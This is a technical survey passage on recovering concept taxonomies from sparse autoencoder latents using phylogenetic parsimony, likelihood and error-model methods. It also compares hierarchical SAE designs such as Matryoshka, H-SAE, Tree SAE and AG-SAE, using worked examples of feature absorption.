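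*DOLLOP* (Felsenstein, 1993), the manual for a Dollo parsimony program, lists the method's assumptions. Characters must evolve independently, and branches must not be so unequal that two changes on a long branch are as likely as one on a short branch. Gaps that share a cause violate the independence assumption. Because Dollo parsimony lets each character appear only once, it is also sensitive to latents that fire where they shouldn't. In one of the hierarchies in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, images of angels fall under birds. If a "bird" latent fired on angels, Dollo parsimony would have to place its appearance at a common ancestor of angels and birds and remove it from every other group descended from that ancestor.

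### Weighting and compatibility

Biologists sometimes give less weight to characters that need many changes. This can reinforce an error in the first tree, because that tree determines which characters lose weight. In the example with two animal latents, the search first selects the false tree, on which "bird" needs two changes. If we halve the weight of "bird" and search again, the false tree's lead grows from 1 to 1.5. Counting animal latents with identical patterns as one character would be better, but would only restore the tie.

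Compatibility methods go further and discard conflicting characters, keeping the largest set that fits one tree perfectly. Scotland and Steel studied these methods for data in which some characters fit the true tree exactly and others are random. They give a condition under which parsimony fails badly. With 100 concepts and ten clean latents whose smaller groups average five concepts, the condition holds once there are more than 216 random latents. At least 10¹⁰⁰ trees are then expected to contain none of the ten clean groups yet need fewer changes than a fully resolved tree that contains them all. Compatibility does much better, because the chance that even one pair among about 217 random latents is compatible is below one in ten million.

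That advantage may not carry over to SAEs. Scotland and Steel's random characters are on for about half the taxa, whereas most latents fire on few concepts. If two latents each fire on three random concepts out of 100, their sets are disjoint, and so compatible by chance, about 91% of the time. Compatibility also doesn't solve the owl problem. Two animal latents with the same gap are compatible with each other and with "fish", and because there are two of them, the method keeps them and rejects "bird". Felsenstein's 1978 proof of inconsistency also covers compatibility methods.

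### Removing or marking suspect entries

If researchers know which latents have gaps, they can remove those latents. Without the two animal latents, the true tree needs 2 changes and the alternative needs 3, so parsimony favors the true tree. If the table included several plants, however, removing the animal latents would also remove the evidence separating plants from animals.

A more precise remedy is to mark only the doubtful entries as unknown. In Fitch's algorithm, an unknown leaf starts with the set {0, 1}. If owl is unknown for both animal latents, each latent requires one change on either tree, and the true tree needs 4 changes in total while the other needs 5. Jansson also describes an algorithm by Pe'er and colleagues that fills in missing entries to produce a perfect phylogeny, if one exists. Here it would have to fill in a 1 for owl. "Animal" and "bird" both fire on sparrow, so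 one set must contain the other. Since "bird" does not fire on trout, the "animal" set must contain the "bird" set, which includes owl.

The method can no longer determine where owl belongs if the owl latent has also absorbed the bird component. With both entries unknown, owl could be a bird, an animal that is not a bird, or not an animal at all. The algorithm in *Efficient Enumeration of the Directed Binary Perfect Phylogenies from Incomplete Data* (2012) can list all such solutions, but nothing in the table favors one over another.

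Researchers also need a way to find the gaps without using the taxonomy they are trying to recover. Chanin and colleagues' test relies on a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also suggest looking for a mismatch between a latent's encoder and its direction, because absorption in their artificial data distorted the general latent's encoder but left its direction correct. They caution that a mismatch can have other causes.

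This result suggests that researchers could fill in the table by measuring how far an activation extends along the bird latent's direction, instead of recording whether the latent fires. In the earlier penguin example, the activations **b** and **b** + **p** both extend a distance of 1 along **b**, even when the bird latent doesn't fire on the penguin. No one appears to have tested this method for tree building. Its measurements would be continuous, so they would need a cutoff, and because latent directions overlap in real models, some concepts would score above zero on categories they don't belong to. The method also cannot restore a broad latent that splitting has removed from the dictionary.

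## Likelihood models of concepts changing along a tree

Parsimony counts a change on a long branch the same as a change on a short one, so it can pair two atypical concepts such as penguin and eel. Likelihood methods treat change as more probable on longer branches. They need a candidate tree, a length for each branch, and a model that gives the probability of change along a branch of that length. The likelihood of the tree is the probability it gives the observed data. Researchers adjust the branch lengths to maximize this probability, do the same for other trees, and keep the tree with the highest likelihood.

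### The pruning algorithm for latents that are on or off

In the two-state symmetric model, a latent starts on or off with equal probability at the root and flips with some probability on each branch. Its states at the internal nodes are unobserved, so the likelihood is a sum over every possible combination of those states. A rooted tree of 26 animals has 25 internal nodes and therefore about 34 million combinations. Felsenstein's pruning algorithm computes the same sum by working from the leaves towards the root, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of leaves.

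In the earlier example of long-branch attraction, the true tree pairs penguin with sparrow and eel with trout. The flip probability is 0.4 on the branches to penguin and eel and 0.1 on the other three. Suppose a latent fires only on penguin and eel.

1. For each possible state of the node above the birds, calculate the probability of what we see below it. If the node is off, penguin's branch must flip and sparrow's must not, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If it is on, the result is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.
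2. Do the same for the node above the fish. The values are again 0.36 and 0.06.
3. Carry the fish values across the middle branch. If the bird node is off, they become 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.33. If it is on, they become 0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.09.
4. Multiply the values for each state of the bird node and average over the two states: ½(0.36 × 0.33 + 0.06 × 0.09) = 0.062.

The reverse pattern, with the latent on for sparrow and trout only, is equally probable, so the two patterns together have the 12.4% probability from the previous section. For a table of independent latents, we multiply the probabilities of their patterns or, more conveniently, add the logarithms.

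Under parsimony, this pattern counts as support for pairing penguin with eel, but under the likelihood model it is common even on the true tree. Likelihood therefore corrects parsimony's error, but this takes a lot of data. If every pattern occurred in exactly its expected proportion, either wrong tree would fit best with its middle branch shrunk to zero, which turns it into a star. The true tree's log-likelihood would be higher than the star's by about 0.00116 per character. With 2,048 characters, the difference would be 2.4, making the data about 11 times as probable on the true tree. With 10,000 characters, the data would be about 100,000 times as probable.

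Most SAE latents are off for most concepts, so the symmetric model doesn't fit them well. Researchers could use a model in which latents switch off more readily than they switch on, and pruning would work the same way.

Latents that fire on none of the concepts are constant characters, which can also mislead maximum likelihood. *A Short Proof that Phylogenetic Tree Reconstruction by Maximum Likelihood is Hard* (Roch, 2006) recounts Tuffley and Steel's result that adding enough constant characters to a data set makes maximum likelihood choose the most parsimonious tree. The constant characters push the estimated flip probabilities towards zero, so the tree that needs the fewest flips becomes the most likely. A dictionary with 65,000 latents would contain many that never fire on 26 animals, so including them could bring back parsimony's mistakes. Leaving them out without a correction would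 make change look more frequent than it is. Biologists' Mkv model corrects for this by calculating each character's probability given that it varies.

### Brownian motion for continuous activations

For continuous activations, researchers can replace the flips with Brownian motion, in which each coordinate drifts at random along the branches. The concept vectors then follow a joint normal distribution. In any one coordinate, the covariance of two concepts is proportional to the length of the path they share from the root. Suppose the root lies halfway along the middle branch of the introduction's tree, where penguin's branch has length 5 and the sparrow and middle branches have length 1. Penguin then has a variance of 5.5, and sparrow has 1.5. Their covariance is 0.5, and either bird's covariance with a fish is zero.

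Let **X** be a table with *n* concepts as rows and *k* coordinates as columns, and let every row of **M** be the vector at the root. **T** contains the shared path lengths, and **Σ** contains the covariances between coordinates. The log-likelihood is

$$\log L=-\tfrac12\Big[nk\log 2\pi+k\log|\mathbf T|+n\log|\mathbf\Sigma|+\mathrm{tr}\big(\mathbf\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf X-\mathbf M)^{\top}\mathbf T^{-1}(\mathbf X-\mathbf M)\big)\Big].$$

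*Fast Bayesian Inference of Phylogenies from Multiple Continuous Characters* (Zhang, Drummond and Mendes, 2023) adds this model to the program BEAST 2. Their implementation can infer the tree, which most other programs for continuous traits need as an input.

**Σ** stops correlated coordinates from counting as separate evidence. In an earlier example, 2,048 coordinates were equivalent to only about 41 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would multiply differences in log-likelihood by about 50, so a real difference of 0.1, which is practically a tie, would look like odds of about 150 to 1.

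However, **Σ** is hard to estimate. For 2,048 coordinates it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, while 26 concepts provide only 25 independent differences. If **Σ** is unrestricted, its variance can be close to zero in the directions in which the concepts don't differ. The likelihood then grows without limit on every tree, so researchers can't use it to choose between trees. Zhang, Drummond and Mendes let users fix the correlations in advance, for example at a shrinkage estimate, which makes noisy correlations less extreme. For concepts, researchers could estimate **Σ** from the whole vocabulary, as Park and colleagues did for whitening, but this could also give less weight to the directions that separate broad groups.

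The Gaussian version of pruning replaces each pair of siblings with a weighted average of their vectors. If penguin's branch has length 5 and sparrow's has length 1, penguin gets a weight of 1/6 and sparrow 5/6, because a vector is expected to drift less along a shorter branch. The average estimates the vector for bird from these two species, and researchers could compare it with the model's actual vector for "bird".

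Activations also vary between prompts, which researchers usually model by adding a noise variance to the diagonal of **T**. *Viral genetic variation accounts for a third of variability* uses such a term to divide differences in the amount of HIV in patients' blood into a part that follows the virus's family tree and a remainder. The same division could show how much of the variation in concepts a tree describes. It requires either branch lengths from another source or measurements of each concept in several prompts, because when researchers estimate branch lengths from the same activations, extra noise has the same effect as longer branches to the leaves.

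### When similarity levels off

Under the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process described earlier, the covariance of two concepts a distance *d* apart is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2a}\,e^{-a d},$$

where σ² sets the rate of random drift and *a* the strength of the pull towards a central value. *Beyond Family Labels* (2026), which uses the process to help reconstruct the 3D shapes of birds, notes that it becomes Brownian motion as *a* approaches zero.

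Researchers can therefore use likelihood to choose between the squared and logarithmic distances that the two models imply. They could estimate *a* together with the branch lengths, instead of deciding in advance which theory of concept geometry is right.

### Letting a tree compete with other structures

Statisticians call a tree-shaped model with unobserved nodes a latent tree model. They often fit such models by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current flip probabilities to calculate the probability of each hidden state. In the pruning example, the bird node is off with probability 0.1188/0.1242, or 96%, so penguin's branch counts as 0.96 of a flip. The maximisation step averages these fractional counts over all the latents to get new flip probabilities. A round never lowers the likelihood, but Choi and colleagues warn that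 the result depends on the starting point and can be a local optimum, so EM is not guaranteed to find the true tree.

A tree with more branches can always fit at least as well as the same tree with some branches removed. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this with a penalty. In the form where higher is better, it is

$$\mathrm{BIC}=\log L-\frac{m}{2}\log N,$$

where *m* is the number of free parameters and *N* the number of characters. For the four animals, the true tree has one more branch than a star. With 2,048 characters, that branch costs 3.8 but improves the log-likelihood by only 2.4, so BIC selects the star. It would take about 3,500 characters to favour the tree. A fully resolved tree of 26 concepts has 23 more branches than a star and would have to improve the log-likelihood by about 88. Unlike neighbor joining, this procedure can conclude that the data don't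 support any groups.

Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008) presented a model that compares trees with flat groups, chains, rings and grids. Each structure is a set of linked nodes, and a feature is more probable if linked items have similar values. On a tree, this amounts to Brownian motion. The model combines the fit with a preference for simpler structures. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016) report that the model finds a tree for animals and a ring for colours.

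This approach suits concepts that differ in two ways at once. Penguin, sparrow, dolphin and dog are either birds or mammals, and live either in water or on land. They fit a two-by-two grid in which penguin is next to both sparrow and dolphin, whereas a tree can pair it with only one of them. But the model can select only from the forms its designers supplied, which Lake and colleagues criticise as a strong built-in assumption. They propose learning a sparse network of links instead.

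### Absorption as a missed observation

The models so far treat every zero in the table as a real absence. Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they reconstruct the history of a tumour from the DNA of single cells, because their methods often miss mutations that are present. Jahn, Kuipers and Beerenwinkel (2016), in *Tree inference for single-cell data*, address it with a program called SCITE. They assume that each mutation arises only once and is never lost, so the true table would fit a tree perfectly. The observed table differs from it through two kinds of error: the program sees a mutation that isn't there with probability α, and misses one that is there with probability β. If *E* is the true table and *D* the observed one, the likelihood is

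$$P(D\mid E)=\prod_{i,j}P(D_{ij}\mid E_{ij}).$$

SCITE searches by making random changes to the tree and can estimate β at the same time. In our setting, latents would correspond to mutations and concepts to cells. If an "animal" latent is absorbed and doesn't fire on owl, that would count as a missed observation.

The error rates are within the range that SCITE was designed to handle. Its three tumour data sets had estimated miss rates of about 10%, 16% and 43%, while average absorption rates on the first-letter task reach about 35%. In simulations with 20 mutations, about 60 cells were enough for very good trees, and SCITE's estimates of β were close to the true values. Jahn and colleagues also tested "doublets", in which two cells are sequenced as one, much as the average vector for "crane" mixes a bird with a machine. Errors rose steadily with the number of doublets, but the trees were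 still good when 10% or 20% of the samples were doublets. However, all the simulations set α at one in 100,000, and SAE latents probably fire wrongly much more often than that.

We can apply the error model to the previous section's example, in which "animal" latents miss owl, one "bird" latent fires on sparrow and owl, and one "fish" latent fires on trout and salmon. The false tree puts owl beside oak. Let β be 19.1%, the highest baseline absorption rate that Jin and colleagues measured, and let α be 1%, an invented value:

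| Animal latents that miss owl | Parsimony changes, true and false tree | Likelihood, true against false tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 4 | 5.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 6 and 5 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 and 6 | 1 to 5.2 |

On the true tree, each animal latent has missed owl once, whereas the false tree is best explained by treating "bird" as an animal-wide latent that missed both fish. The error model therefore tolerates one more gap than parsimony does, but enough gaps on the same animal still produce the wrong tree.

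SCITE's formula multiplies the error probabilities, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Absorption errors aren't independent, because one owl latent can cause all the gaps. A model that gave each concept a 10% probability of losing every animal latent at once would favour the true tree by nearly 3 to 1 for any small number of shared gaps. But it would also make a plant easier to mistake for an animal that had lost all its animal latents.

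A better model would use the fact that we can see which narrow latents are active. The chance that "bird" fires on a concept should depend both on whether the concept is a bird and on whether a latent such as "penguin" is active. Gu gives a general form for a variable with two such parents:

$$P(Y=1\mid A_1,A_2)=c_0+c_1A_1+c_2A_2+c_{12}A_1A_2.$$

For absorption, *A*₁ could represent being a bird and *A*₂ an active penguin latent. Then *c*₁ would be positive, and *c*₁₂ would be negative and cancel most of *c*₁. But each variable in a latent tree has at most one parent, so this is no longer a tree model, and neither ordinary pruning nor the identifiability proofs for trees would apply.

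Later tumour methods keep this assumption but add data. *Integrative inference of subclonal tumour evolution from single-cell and bulk sequencing data* scores each tree on both single-cell mutations and DNA from mixed tissue. Researchers could similarly combine a table of which latents fire with distances between activations, but both would come from the same network, so they could share the same errors.

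### Searching for the best tree

Roch proves that finding the maximum-likelihood tree is NP-hard, and so is getting within a certain constant factor of the best log-likelihood. *Small Maximum Likelihood on Fixed Cavender–Farris–Neyman Trees* (Foroughmand-Araabi and Goliaei, 2026) studies the easier but still difficult task of fitting the flip probabilities on a given two-state tree. It proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can come as close to the optimum as desired, but the running time rises extremely fast with the accuracy. *Phase transition in the sample complexity of likelihood-based phylogeny inference* (2015) notes that good heuristics have made maximum likelihood the standard approach in biology despite its worst-case difficulty. Search is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a taxonomy of a few dozen concepts.

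An incorrect model is a more serious problem. Maximum likelihood converges on the true tree if the model is right, but it can converge on a wrong one if different characters follow different branch lengths, as in the mixtures described earlier. More data then increases the support for the wrong tree.

Baron, Amin and Wilson (2026), in *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes*, simulate trees and sequences from a realistic model of evolution and train a neural network to infer the tree from the sequences, which avoids writing down a likelihood. Their method is as accurate as the standard program IQ-TREE on simple data and more accurate on realistic data. A similar approach might work for absorption, which is hard to express as a formula but easy to reproduce. Researchers could generate activations from known trees, train SAEs on them, and train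 a second network to recover the trees from the latents. The result would depend on how closely the artificial activations resembled real ones.

### Likelihood models on network representations

No one appears to have used likelihood to infer an unknown tree of concepts from a network's activations. The closest studies apply a Brownian motion model to a network's vectors for species or proteins, using a known tree.

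Gorstein, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestral Sequences Cannot be Accurately Reconstructed via Interpolation*, trained autoencoders on simulated protein sequences and used maximum likelihood to estimate the vectors of the ancestral sequences. Because the sequences were simulated, the team could compare each estimate with the true ancestor's vector. The average error was 4% to 19% of the vector's length in two dimensions and 16% to 37% in 20 dimensions. The errors were partly systematic because ancestors near the edge of the space often lay farther out than their descendants, so averaging the descendants gave estimates too close to the centre. Gorstein and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that clustering such vectors identified large groups more accurately than a tree from the program FastTree did, but small groups less accurately.

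Xu, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) had more difficulty with raw vectors in *Generating the Unheard*. They tried to reconstruct the calls of ancestral birds from a network's vectors for recordings of 21 species of flycatcher and 19 species of tit. Applying Brownian motion directly to the vectors produced noisy sounds, but the results improved after they learned a projection in which squared distances followed the known tree. A researcher looking for an unknown concept tree would need a reference taxonomy to learn such a projection.

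Software exists for inferring trees from continuous traits, including the program that Hunt and colleagues considered for their beetles and the BEAST 2 model. The latter produces trees scaled in time, a scale with no clear meaning for concepts, so researchers would have to interpret its branch lengths as amounts of change.

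## Hierarchies learned inside dictionaries

The methods described so far treat SAE latents as traits of concepts such as owl and trout. Interpretability researchers more often treat the latents themselves as the concepts and link them, so that a "penguin" latent becomes the child of a "bird" latent. Some add the links to an already trained dictionary, while others learn the dictionary and the links together.

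### Linking latents that fire together

The simplest rule makes one latent the parent of another if it fires on nearly every input where the other fires. Grandien and colleagues apply this rule to SAEs for image models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*. They link two latents if the parent fires in at least 90% of the cases where the child does, giving more weight to images on which the child fires strongly. They then remove any link that a longer path already implies. If "animal" is linked to "bird" and "bird" to "penguin", they drop the direct link from "animal" to "penguin".

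With a threshold of 100%, this would match the perfect phylogeny construction described earlier, except when sets partly overlap. No perfect phylogeny can include both "bird" and "lives in water", but the graph keeps both latents and gives "penguin" two parents.

The 90% threshold also allows for some absorption. Suppose "animal" never fires on owls but fires on all other birds, and owls account for 5% of the inputs on which "bird" fires. "Animal" still fires on 95% of those inputs, so its link to "bird" remains, and "owl" stays below "animal" as long as "bird" fires on owls. In the parsimony example, the same gap could move owl next to oak. But if the owl latent has also absorbed the bird component, "owl" loses its link to "bird" and may end up alone.

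*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily" because a separate latent covered that name. A rule that links latents when they fire together would miss the relation between these two latents if applied only within the larger dictionary. Researchers could still recover it by linking the "Lily" latent to the broad latent in the smaller dictionary.

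### Unrelated latents that also fire together

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, argue that a parent should fire whenever its child does, but that this isn't enough to make it a parent. In one of their two examples from SAEs for GPT-2 small, a latent fired on about 20% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning. Its direction was close to the one along which activations vary most. Most of the specific latents they could interpret fired only when this latent did, so the co-firing rule would make it their parent.

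In the other example, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. The rule counts any activation above zero as firing, so it classifies political parties as a kind of time.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on directions. They train a linear classifier to find the direction **d**\* that best separates the tokens on which the child fires from all others. If **d**₍c₎ and **d**₍p₎ are the directions of the child and parent latents, the score is

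$$\min\big(\mathbf d^{*}\cdot\mathbf d_c,\;\mathbf d^{*}\cdot\mathbf d_p\big).$$

If the classifier finds exactly the direction of the earlier penguin activation, **b** + **p**, the bird and penguin latents each have a cosine of 0.71 with it, so the score is 0.71. An unrelated parent would score near zero. In the main test, a pair passes if both latents are among the five most similar to **d**\*. This test is hard for distant ancestors to pass, since several narrower latents could be closer to penguin than "animal" is.

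### Building the hierarchy into training

In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest of the nested dictionaries uses only the first few latents, and each larger one adds more. Every dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it, so the main part of the training objective is

$$\sum_{m}\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}_m\rVert^2,$$

where **x̂**₍m₎ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. This discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a bird latent but no penguin latent. Its squared error on a penguin is 1 if the bird latent fires fully, and 2 if it doesn't fire.

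Some absorption will probably remain if training also penalises the strength of latents, according to a calculation that Bussmann and colleagues do not make. Absorbing a share δ of the bird component lowers the penalty by λδ and raises the small dictionary's error by δ², so the total is lowest at δ = λ/2. The small dictionary can also distort the bird direction. If a fifth of the birds are penguins, the single direction that best reconstructs all the birds leans about 13 degrees from **b** towards **p**.

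In artificial data with a known tree of features, Bussmann and colleagues found that parent latents in an ordinary SAE stopped firing when a child fired, while those in a Matryoshka SAE kept firing. But Matryoshka training only encourages general latents to come before specific ones. It doesn't specify which latent is the parent of which, so researchers still have to add the links afterwards. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the latents may also change if researchers retrain the SAE.

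Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the links between parent and child latents into the network's design. In their H-SAE, each top-level latent is the parent of the sublatents in its own small SAE. The small SAE runs only when its parent latent fires, and it uses only one sublatent at a time. The design follows Park and colleagues' theory by treating each sublatent as a refinement added to its parent. The idea that a child may be active only with its parent is older than SAEs. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites earlier work by Jenatton and colleagues on tree-structured sparse coding.

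H-SAE reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 2B better than an ordinary SAE did, and it absorbed fewer first-letter features. The evidence that its hierarchy is meaningful is mostly examples. A latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce and engagement, and a latent for the Bay Area has one for Stanford. The concepts in each group are clearly related, but they don't form a taxonomy, because divorce is not a kind of marriage and Stanford is not a kind of Bay Area.

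*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the similarly named HSAE, which instead connects four complete SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 latents. A latent's parent is the latent in the next smaller dictionary with the most similar encoder vector. The method reassigns parents every 5,000 training steps and leaves the 20% of latents with the weakest matches without a parent.

HSAE also has a training term that penalises the difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's contributions. If "penguin" is the only child of "bird" that fires, this term is zero only when the two contributions are equal, which would erase the difference between penguins and other birds. The team gives the term a small weight of 0.01. During training, they also randomly replace a parent's contribution with its children's at a rate of 5%.

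One of the resulting trees divides time into daily and longer timescales. It then divides the daily branch into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day such as morning. Luo and colleagues regard splitting in wider dictionaries as evidence of a hierarchy in the model. But the earlier example of two round clusters showed that a dictionary can split a concept that has no subgroups. Luo and colleagues' method also doesn't guarantee that a parent fires whenever its child does.

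Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE arranges the latents of one dictionary in two or four layers and gives each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. It sets a child's strength to zero unless its parent fires, so a child never fires without its parent. Training also requires the first layer alone, the first two layers together, and so on to reconstruct the activation, which encourages parent and child to contribute to the same concept.

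During training, the method moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that fire often or on poorly reconstructed inputs. It picks these parents because they need more capacity, without regard to meaning, so a meaningful relation between a moved latent and its new parent has to develop in later training. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs contain many more pairs that pass both of their conditions than Matryoshka SAEs do. They acknowledge that some links still fail the condition on directions and that many latents never fire.

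### Testing the hierarchies on image models

Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a good hierarchy:

1. Each latent has a recognisable meaning.
2. A child is more specific than its parent.
3. Children of the same parent resemble one another.
4. The parent fires when the child does.
5. The parent usually fires at least as strongly as the child.
6. When the parent fires, at least one of its children usually fires too.
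7. The parent fires more strongly when its children do.

They tested six types of SAE on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B. The TopK SAE is the standard type and uses a fixed number of latents per input. EWG-SAE penalises some groups of latents more than others. MP-SAE chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. Two Matryoshka SAEs nest either the size of the dictionary, as Bussmann and colleagues do, or the number of latents that may be active. The sixth type is H-SAE, which provides its own links. For the others, the team built graphs with the co-firing rule. On CLIP, the graphs had these average sizes over three training runs:

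| SAE type | Latents in graph | First level | Second level | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 161 | 1,880 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 139 | 833 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 84 | 926 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested active latents | 3,341 | 371 | 1,823 | 1,147 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 5,776 | 0 |

Each dictionary had about 6,100 latents, so many were left out of the graph for every dictionary except H-SAE. Only the Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active latents had many latents below the second level. Some of that depth may come from near-duplicates, because about 1,700 of its latents had a sibling such that both fired on more than half of the images where either did.

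The team measured how specific a latent is by comparing the images that activate it. Images of penguins should resemble one another more than images of animals do. On ImageNet's known hierarchy of image classes, this measure put child and parent in the right order 94% of the time. In H-SAE, the images that activated a latent were hardly more alike than random ones, and the children almost always appeared less specific than their parents. One parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

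H-SAE's design forces parent and child features to fire together, as required, but the children often had no coherent meaning. This result comes from image representations and might not hold for the text activations that Muchane and colleagues used. But the main patterns were similar for all three image models, which suggests that the problem lies more in how researchers train SAEs than in the particular model.

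In the standard TopK SAE, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar in meaning. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes placed specific latents below general ones only about as often as expected by chance. Some groups were based on language rather than appearance or kind. One latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, probably because CLIP learned from images paired with text.

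### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues use the term "soft absorption" for cases where a strong child weakens its parent. They found it in every type of SAE for which they could build a sizeable graph. On average, the strengths of parents and children rose together, but in many groups one rose as the other fell.

The earlier penguin example can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the bird latent's encoder vector is **b** − 0.3**p** and an activation is **b** + *s***p**, where *s* measures how strongly the model represents penguin. The bird latent's strength is then 1 − 0.3*s*, or zero if this is negative. Its strength is 0.7 when *s* is 1, 0.4 when *s* is 2, and zero when *s* is 4. The same encoder can therefore produce both soft absorption and a complete failure to fire.

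This also explains why forcing parents to fire whenever their children fire doesn't solve the problem. The parent has to stay above zero, but there is still an incentive, which Dorrell identified, to move its content into the child, so its strength can still fall. If a tree were built from how strongly "bird" fires, the most distinctive birds would then look the least like birds.

### Latents with several parents

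A dog latent could belong under both canine and domestic animal, but H-SAE, HSAE and Tree SAE allow each latent only one parent. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, therefore developed AG-SAE, which chooses up to three parents for each latent and can also leave it without any. It evaluates the parents as a set. For a child *c* and a possible set of parents *P*, the main score is

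$$S(c,P)=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert f_c\mathbf d_c-\sum_{p\in P}f_p\mathbf d_p\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert f_c\mathbf d_c\rVert^2},$$

where *f* is a latent's strength, **d** is its direction, and the averages cover inputs on which the child fires. The score is 1 if the parents' contributions add up exactly to the child's.

Suppose a penguin latent contributes a bird component, an aquatic component and a component of its own, all perpendicular and of length 1. If "bird" is the only parent, it explains one of the three components, so the score is 1/3. "Aquatic" alone also scores 1/3. The two together score 2/3, so the method ranks the pair above either one alone.

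A set of parent latents must score higher than all its subsets and other sets of the same size. All its members must fire together on at least 40% of the inputs where the child fires, and the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what the parents provide. The method adds the best sets first and rejects any that would make a latent its own ancestor.

AG-SAE then uses the graph to adjust the dictionary. In the earlier example of partial absorption, it would move the absorbed δ**b** from the penguin latent back to the bird latent, which would then fire at 1 on penguins instead of 1 − δ. In a separate test on a trained SAE, one adjustment of this kind reduced measured absorption from 42% to 28% with almost no change in reconstruction. The full method alternates between choosing parents and updating the dictionary until both nearly stop changing.

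Shen and colleagues first tested AG-SAE on artificial data with 24 known features. Eight had no parent, eight had one, and eight had two. A feature with two parents could occur only when both parents did.

| Method | Features found | No parent (of 8) | One parent (of 8) | Two parents (of 8) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 24 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 19 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
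| Tree SAE | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| HSAE | 23 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| AG-SAE | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

The plain and Matryoshka SAEs are scored as correct on the eight features without parents only because they don't produce links. The plain SAE found all 24 features, so a dictionary can be complete without containing a hierarchy.

The test data favoured AG-SAE, since HSAE and Tree SAE cannot represent the eight features with two parents. But HSAE and Tree SAE also recovered only two of the eight single-parent features, which their design allows. The data had as many dimensions as features, so recovering the features was easier than it would be from a language model's activations, where many features probably share each dimension.

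### AG-SAE on a language model

AG-SAE learned four dictionaries on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with 30,720 latents in total. About 65% of the latents had no links, and the longest chain had nine latents. Among latents with parents, 23.55% had more than one, compared with 24.82% with biomedical text and 32.81% in Qwen3.5 2B.

The team checked samples of links in three ways, using activations that had played no part in choosing them:

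- **Prediction:** The parents had to predict the child's contribution better than no parents, a subset of them or a comparable alternative set.
- **New information:** Adding the child had to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieved.
- **Meaning:** A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had to judge from descriptions, and for single parents also from example texts, that the child was a more specific concept. With several parents, they had to cover the child's meaning together, and each had to be relevant.

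In AG-SAE, 69.56% of the 1,600 sampled relations passed all three checks. The first three columns of the table cover relations with one parent, and the last covers every kind of relation that a method allows:

| Method | Prediction | New information | Meaning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.75% | 97.00% | 76.88% | 69.56% |
| HSAE | 92.88% | 92.13% | 56.88% | 51.13% |
| Plain SAE, links added later | 71.50% | 75.50% | 69.13% | 40.63% |
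| Matryoshka SAE, links added later | 60.38% | 66.25% | 30.38% | 25.44% |
| Tree SAE | 24.63% | 24.13% | 23.25% | 18.75% |

The checks on prediction and new information closely resemble the criteria AG-SAE uses to choose parents, so its high scores on them are partly a result of its design. The check on meaning is more independent, and there AG-SAE leads the plain SAE by only about eight percentage points on single-parent relations. The lead is larger on relations with several parents, where AG-SAE scores 75.00% and the plain SAE scores 58.25%.

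The plain SAE also did better on meaning than HSAE, although Luo and colleagues had found that HSAE's links were better than links added afterwards. The two teams used different rules to add those links. Luo and colleagues linked the separate SAEs with the same similarity rule as HSAE, which gives most latents a parent. Shen and colleagues kept only links above a co-firing threshold, so weak matches didn't count against the plain SAE.

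Tree SAE had the lowest absorption of the five methods but the least reliable links. Absorption can hide a hierarchy, but removing it doesn't ensure correct links.

One of AG-SAE's multi-parent latents fires on references to appellants, the people who bring an appeal. Its three parents respond to appellate language, forms of words such as "appeal", and parties to a lawsuit. The child latent fires on 484 tokens and all three parents fire together on 448, with 442 tokens in common. Together, the parents describe an appellant reasonably well, but one of them represents a word form rather than a broader category.

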